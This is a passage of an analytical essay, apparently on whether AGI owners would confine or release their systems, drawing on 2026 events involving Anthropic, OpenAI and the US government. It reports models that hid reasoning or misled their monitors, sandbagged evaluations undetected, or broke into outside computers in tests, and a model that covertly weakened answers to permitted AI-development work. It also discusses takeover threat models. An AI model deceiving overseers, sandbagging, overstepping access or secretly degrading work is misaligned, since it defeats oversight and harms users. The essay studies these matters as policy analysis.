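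Amodei thinks regulation would work better than voluntary limits, because it would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. Regulation would be easier to defend in court than a pact between the owners, especially a pact to keep their AGIs off the market altogether, because customers would lose access to the systems while the companies went on using them.

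## Whether the decision stays with the owner

The sixth premise is that the decision belongs to the owner. But the owner of an AGI will probably be a company, with directors, investors and employees who may disagree, and its government can overrule all of them. In 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models, and later that year made the company cut off access to two models it had already released. A government can therefore press an owner to restrict access to its system or to allow more uses of it.

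### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

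The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but the company plainly thought the order was mistaken and still obeyed it the same day.

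The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Gold (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which allowed access for "certain trusted partners" but didn't permit Anthropic to release Fable. The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), and Anthropic planned to reopen Fable to the public the next day. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards and was giving selected government partners wider early access to both models.

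An order like this would also affect an owner with no customers, because it covers staff. Suppose foreign employees account for a third of what the owner in the worked example gets from its system. Losing them would cut its gain from 3 to 2 a month, and the value of a year's confinement would fall from 26 to 14. An owner that had released the system would lose more. If the order cut off every customer for the whole six-month lead, it would lose all 36 it expected to earn. The risk of such an order is therefore a reason to keep the system in-house.

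In its earlier dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted the company to allow more uses of its models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", which stops contractors from using its AI in their military work. Anthropic sued and, as Gold reports, has won at least one early ruling. An owner who refuses to release a boxed AGI to the military can expect a similar dispute.

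### What a government can forbid, direct or seize

Export controls are probably the easiest of these powers to use. American rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order can apply within a company's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as an escalation and tells developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. But export controls only limit who may have a technology, and don't let the government take it or decide what the owner does with it.

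The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders, so an owner might have to run its AGI for the army. It is less clear that the Act would let him order a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

Seizing the system would be harder. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, but the president generally needs authority from Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Compensation for a company worth as much as Anthropic could also be enormous. Christiano predicts that others would confiscate a dangerously powerful firm's assets, which is believable mainly because Congress could pass a new law if it were frightened enough.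 China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 already requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

I know of no comparable power that would make an owner sell the public access to its AGI. An American company can usually decline to sell a product, although competition law makes some exceptions.

Governments can often get what they want by asking. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it to a small group of vetted partners instead. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

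*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he doesn't name them or explain what would have happened if a company had refused, so we can't tell how much of this was compulsory. Still, officials may examine an owner's best system even if the owner keeps it in-house.

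### Who gains from a secret weakness in encryption

The cryptography findings of 2026 are the best example so far of an unreleased model producing something its owner couldn't safely publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

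The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

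According to VandeHei, private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but they hadn't done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

The NSA then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reads the joint statement as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI are both still running tests, since they wrote that slowing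 legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If that reading is right, two companies that had obeyed the government or done as it asked in June didn't fully comply this time.

Anthropic did publish some of its cryptographic work. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) note in *The world is not ending* that earlier the same week it had announced a theoretical attack on standards built for the quantum era, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The company apparently decides case by case what to publish and lets the government help decide about the most dangerous findings.

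A way to read other people's encrypted messages would be very valuable, but a company could hardly use it without committing a crime, whereas an intelligence agency could. The state may therefore gain more than the owner from some of the most valuable things a boxed AGI can find, so it has good reason to want access to the system and to keep foreigners away from it. Two companies found such weaknesses in encryption without sharing their work, which again shows that secrecy gives little protection against a close rival.

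### Employees who disagree

Employees can also limit what an owner does, because they run the system and know what it can do. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

In November 2026, some of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees closest to the leading models thought their employers should never release them. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

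The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Many feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models.

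That reply fits what happened in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into Hugging Face. It also weakens the case for keeping a model in-house out of fear of it. If staff can't control the system in tests, giving it the company's code and chips is dangerous even if no customer uses it. If the models are that hard to control, the employees who want training to stop have the more consistent position, but an owner who agreed with them would have no new AGI to confine.

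Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, so we can't tell from her report how common these views are. The report had some political effect. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year.

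Staff may lose this influence as AI systems take over their work. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak worries about governments using AI agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after political opponents. A company that replaced most of its researchers with an AGI would also have fewer people to object. Its owner would then be freer to act than any owner is today, which is part of what worries critics of secrecy.

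### The case against a secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects the first AGI to be a closely guarded secret for some months. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies usually announce a new ability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to lengthen this gap while they use the system to build better ones, because they will fear a public backlash, rivals who race harder, and enemies who might get the project shut down.

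He also predicts that they will tell the White House. If they hid the project from the president and an employee went to him, the president might close it. But if they told him early and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would probably treat an employee who went to him as a traitor.

Kokotajlo calls this unsafe because so few people would check the system. Perhaps a few dozen would judge whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong aims that this group believes to be safe. He estimates that opening the project to outside scientists could multiply the brainpower studying these problems by 10 to 1,000.

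He calls it unethical because, even if the system did what it was told, a tiny group would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They could use that power to take over the government. They might begin with something smaller, such as asking the AGI how to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* raised the same two dangers in April 2025. Stix and colleagues describe a company whose research workforce grows from hundreds of people to the equivalent of tens of millions. Outsiders might not notice how much power the company was gaining until it could disrupt democratic institutions. An AI system with hidden aims could also use its research work to gather computing power and permissions.

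The events of 2026 match part of Kokotajlo's forecast. The administration knew about the cryptography findings early, and the companies and the government kept them from the public for months. But he seems to have underestimated how much companies like to announce their successes. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution within about a week, which also revealed the model behind it. A company that needs investors has reason to advertise an AGI, even one it doesn't plan to sell.

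Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make things worse by starting a race that someone careless or aggressive would win. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps information from people who could hold the owner to account, and does much less to protect the owner's lead.

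He proposes that owners publish their best internal test scores, explain publicly why they think their systems are safe, let employees criticise that explanation, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He doesn't want them to publish the weights. Most of these proposals would require an owner to give up little more than secrecy, but giving researchers access could also let a rival distil its models. If 10,000 researchers each sent 1,600 prompts, they would produce 16 million exchanges, as many as the three Chinese labs in Anthropic's February report had with Claude. Monitoring and vetting would make distillation harder, but a rival would need to recruit only some of the researchers.

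Stix and colleagues make a more modest proposal, in which companies would tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee internal use. In return, governments could offer energy and better security. An owner that wants to stay ahead might accept, since it needs both and would reveal nothing to its rivals. This arrangement would do little about Kokotajlo's fear that company leaders and a few officials will form the small group that holds all the power.

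### Who should have access

Barak instead objects to confinement because he thinks a world in which only a "chosen few" can use the best AI would be very unequal. He wants the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong systems too. In one of his scenarios, a terrorist attack carried out with AI frightens the US government into restricting new models to the labs and national security. Rumours about the secret systems spread, China starts a secret programme, and one side eventually thinks it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

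The usual objection to wide access is that it gives dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever made an early version of this argument in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science".

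Barak accepts part of this reply. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, since it can write patches and watch networks for organisations that can't afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees refusals by models as a way to allow time for better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. For a public service, he relies heavily on monitoring, because a North Korean officer might risk a refusal from an American model but not the discovery of the whole plan.

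Barak also disagrees with people who would restrict powerful models to internal or national security use because public safeguards aren't good enough. He considers those uses the riskiest of all. He argues that if a system is reliable enough to train its own successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough to sell, and that failures are more likely to go unnoticed in a closed setting.

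I find this more convincing as an argument against careless internal use than as an argument for release. The developer can choose and watch its own staff, but if even one in a million of a public service's billion users tried to misuse it, that would be 1,000 people. In its June statement, Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to tricks that get around its safeguards. If a single successful misuse could kill many people, a system might be safe enough for 200 vetted researchers but still too dangerous for everyone else. Barak also works at OpenAI, which earns its money by selling access, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

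A company acting in its own interest can ignore all these arguments unless someone gives it a reason not to. So far, the public has asserted its claim mostly through laws about what owners must report.

### Which laws reach internal use

Most AI law grew out of product rules, which apply when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European laws as of January 2026. The table adds two federal measures from later that year.

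| Measure | Does it reach internal use? | What it asks of the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes | Similar summaries; registration; incident reports within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers |
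| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disputed | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Only when a release is planned | Early access for the government | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, from training onwards | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

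The two state laws mention internal use but leave key terms undefined, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model before some duties apply. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, giving them a legal way to resist. Neither law lets the state see the test results behind a company's summary.

European law is less settled, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats its application to internal systems as an open question. The Act covers companies that put a system into service, which can include their own use, and it may apply to a foreign company if someone uses the system's output in the EU. But it exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. An owner who used a boxed AGI only for AI research could try to use these exemptions, although that is among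 the most worrying uses. If the same system also drafted contracts or ran the payroll, the scientific research exemption would probably not apply.

In the United States, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators demand a company's code and weights but enforce its rules only against systems released to outsiders. The AI accord goes further by covering training. Under its first deadlines, reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, signatories are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

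None of these measures prohibits an owner from keeping an AGI to itself. Several impose more requirements on a company that releases its system than on one that doesn't, which makes confinement slightly easier. The state laws require some disclosure about internal use, but the risk summaries are confidential, so an owner can comply without telling its rivals or the public what it has.

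## Restricted access and weaker copies

The worked example gave the owner two options, but developers who hold a model back usually choose something in between. An owner can give access only to approved partners. It can give the public a weaker or more heavily guarded copy and keep the full version for itself or those partners. Or it can delay and release the same system once it is ready.

Any of these could be worth more to the owner than full release or full confinement, which were each worth 26 in the worked example. If a few partners pay the owner 1 a month on top of the 3 it gains in-house, and their access cuts the lead from 12 months to nine, the total is 3.5 × 9 − 4 = 27.5. A guarded copy sold to everyone might be as risky as full release but earn 5 a month instead of 6, because it turns some requests away. It would also be worth 26 if the lead lasted 7.2 months instead of six, so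 the owner would do better with the guarded copy if its safeguards slowed rivals down by more than about five weeks.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known case. In February, the company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published two larger versions in May and August, and shared the largest with partners who were studying misuse. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was protecting very little, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

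Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

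Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined at the start, and more than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

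Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable model. On 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company said it had made "swift progress" on the safeguards. The public version came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement.

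### One model with two sets of rules

Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted one, have the same weights. Fable has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards, and a few biologists were to get a version without the biology safeguards.

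Most programmers would hardly notice the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, and Fable 5 solved 80%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because a safeguard interrupted about a fifth of Fable's attempts and Opus finished them. In hacking, Fable was only about as good as Opus.

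Biologists lost much more, because Anthropic wasn't confident that it could separate dangerous biology from the rest and so sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus. An owner that withholds an ability because it is dangerous can still profit from using it. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins they worked on yielded strong drug candidates, which the company is investigating.

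Access to Mythos is still restricted, but less tightly than before. The government had both models switched off for part of June, and Anthropic kept the same pairing when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access, for which qualifying security professionals can apply.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic's launch post for Fable listed safeguards on hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The 319-page system card described another, which limited Fable's help with developing leading AI models. Its original wording, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, covered work such as building systems that feed training data to a model, spreading a training run over many computers, and designing AI chips.

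Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user, instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or making small adjustments to the model's parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures are a poor measure of how much the limits mattered, because only a few organisations in the world are building leading models.

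AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

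The secrecy damaged the product. A user who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend weeks on a design that the model could have improved. Nobody working near the forbidden subjects could tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. The secrecy was useful to Anthropic because a rival who can see when a safeguard triggers can keep rewording the request until it doesn't.

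Anthropic partly backed down the day after the launch, keeping the limits but changing how they worked. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking requests already did. The company warned that the new version might block more harmless requests by mistake.

The revised system card attributes them to Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would stop the developers most willing to break that rule.

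If that was the only reason for the limits, it is odd that Anthropic planned trusted-access programmes for security staff and biologists but offered none in its launch post to AI developers who could show that they were careful. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for AI research. The leading company would therefore keep advancing while holding others back, which would increase the imbalance of power. Elsewhere in the system card, a heading refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards".

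The limits probably protected both the public and Anthropic's lead, but the benefit to Anthropic is easier to see. Any rival that got worse help fell a little further behind, whatever its safety record. The public benefited only if Anthropic was more careful than the developers it slowed down. It may have been more careful than some of them, but seven weeks later it disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

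The company may also have had a narrower commercial reason. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* suggests that Anthropic probably trained Fable on internal documents, so a rival who asked about its training methods might learn trade secrets. This is a guess, but an owner whose system helps build its successor would face the same problem, because the system would need to know how the owner builds models.

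### Model 2 and the delay of Astra

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff used it heavily for programming, work by AI agents and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and never means to sell. No outsider had access and the company gave no release date, so of all these models, Model 2 came closest to the one in the argument for confinement.

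Anthropic's measurements, which the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, give mixed evidence of how much the company was holding back. On its general index of ability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. So its advantage was largest in the work that helps an owner most and that the owner would least want its rivals to be able to do.

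thezvi suggests several possible reasons for keeping it in-house. Anthropic might have specialised it for internal tasks, thought it too dangerous to sell, or worried that it would speed up other developers. The same report supports the company's duller explanation, because it also describes a Model 1, which was about as good as the Mythos models and which Anthropic didn't expect to deploy widely either. A company has little to gain from hiding a model no better than one it already sells. Testing and serving another model costs money, and a month of general progress may not have been worth it.

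OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after concluding, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would test the model further and pause any internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

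By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI still thought its new safeguards were good enough for a release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get around its training, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other monitoring to catch the rest.

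OpenAI used all three middle courses within a month. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), approved organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

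OpenAI released Astra before solving every known problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to underperform on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. But OpenAI had found Astra less likely to break safety rules when nobody told it to, and judged that sufficient for release.

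### Fear of misuse or protection of a lead

All these companies gave safety or routine practice as their reason, but an owner protecting its lead could say the same. An owner motivated by safety would behave differently from one protecting its lead.

| | An owner that mainly fears misuse | An owner that mainly protects its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Anyone it trusts to be careful, including rivals | Customers that don't compete with it |
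| What it holds back | The most dangerous abilities | The abilities most useful to rivals |
| When the limits end | When safeguards work or defenders have had time to prepare | When a rival catches up or the owner has something better |
| What it does meanwhile | Tests the system, and uses it less if the system itself is a danger | Uses the system as much as it can |

The list of Glasswing partners fits fear of misuse better than a wish to protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to Google, which builds some of the strongest competing models. A company worried mainly about its lead would have had reason to leave Google out. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to include it. Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, and a project to secure the world's software could hardly leave out the maker of Chrome and Android. Anthropic also argued in its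 announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, but it was writing about countries, and sharing the model with American companies is consistent with that aim.

The companies' choice of which abilities to restrict also suggests that they were trying to prevent misuse. Rivals would most like to copy general reasoning and programming, and Anthropic put these on sale after nine weeks while it kept the hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI divided Astra's abilities in the same way. The limits on AI development are the clear exception. They fit the second column much better than the first, because they covered work that is useful to rivals and does no direct harm.

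The end of each restriction is harder to interpret. Anthropic had said that it would open Mythos-class models to the public when its safeguards were ready, and it did. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in hacking ability in April, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably already small. Goldman also notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. The planned sale gave Anthropic a good financial reason to decide that its safeguards were ready.

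Internal use is even weaker evidence. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos 5 extensively before its release, as an owner protecting its lead would. But an owner that fears criminals would also allow this, since it has no reason to stop its employees from using a model. Only an owner that fears the model itself would cut back, as OpenAI did in August when it paused some of its work on Astra. That pause is the best evidence in the record against the view that companies withhold models only to get ahead, because it slowed OpenAI's research while its main rival carried on.

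In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In its revised policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. This argument makes safety a reason to stay near the front, so safety and self-interest can't be fully separated as motives. A company that believes it is the most careful developer will see protecting its lead as a way to prevent harm, and will want to slow its rivals for the public's sake as well as its own.

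A shortage of chips explains some of the limits without either motive. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks and planned to charge extra for it after that, until the company had enough capacity. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 did later, so it may have been expensive to run. An owner short of chips could easily say it was restricting access out of caution when it would have had to do so anyway.

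### Whether withholding is publicity

Withholding a model also advertises it, because a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell attracts more attention than most product launches do. Critics said this about GPT-2 in 2019 and again about Mythos Preview. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the hidden limits in Fable greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

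The usual reply is that a bluff would quickly fail. *Claude Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's public demonstrations and the cooperation of the biggest technology companies would have made false claims backfire. Anthropic had reported real flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed them. For flaws not yet fixed, it published cryptographic hashes of the details so that anyone could later check that it had known about them.

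Independent measurements also support the claim about hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 tests, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

This answers the charge that the danger was invented. Anthropic may still have wanted the attention, since a company can make an accurate announcement partly because it is good for business. But publicity is a poor explanation for Model 2. Anthropic mentioned that model in a 186-page risk report that also listed the company's own embarrassing mistakes, and said it was only somewhat better than Mythos 5. Publicity is also a poor explanation for the Astra delay, since OpenAI stopped some of its own research.

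The charge points to a bias in the public record, which will tend to make fear of misuse look like a more common reason for restricting access than it is. These cases are public because the companies chose to announce them. An owner that kept a model secret to protect its lead, and had no interest in publicity, would not appear in the record. Model 2 is known only because Anthropic publishes reports on its risks.

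### Why an AGI would be harder to divide

None of these models was an AGI in a sealed box. Employees used them on company networks, and partners reached Mythos through ordinary cloud services. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Greg Brockman thought Astra was an AGI, but OpenAI still sold it. In every case except Model 2, the company apparently gained more from selling some version soon than from keeping all of it in-house. That could change once a system does most of its owner's research.

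Restrictions on access have also failed. According to thezvi, a few contractors got hold of a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk was low, but thezvi worried that someone could have used the access for distillation. About 50,000 people who rated answers for the company also exchanged 133 million messages with its models over almost a year without the biology safeguards, because a label had marked the traffic as internal. These mistakes are embarrassing with today's models, but an owner whose whole advantage depended on one system could lose much of it through a single stolen key.

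A guarded copy works best when the owner can separate the dangerous or valuable abilities from the rest. Owners can separate hacking fairly well, because a classifier can recognise an attack on someone's server. Anthropic found biology much harder and blocked most of it. AI research may be harder still, because so much of it is ordinary programming, statistics and planning. Fable's limits covered a few specialised tasks, but a rival could use the model to fix its software, analyse its experiments and manage its projects. An AGI would be far better at all three. If its owner blocked everything that could help a rival build the next system, the owner would have little left to sell to anyone else.
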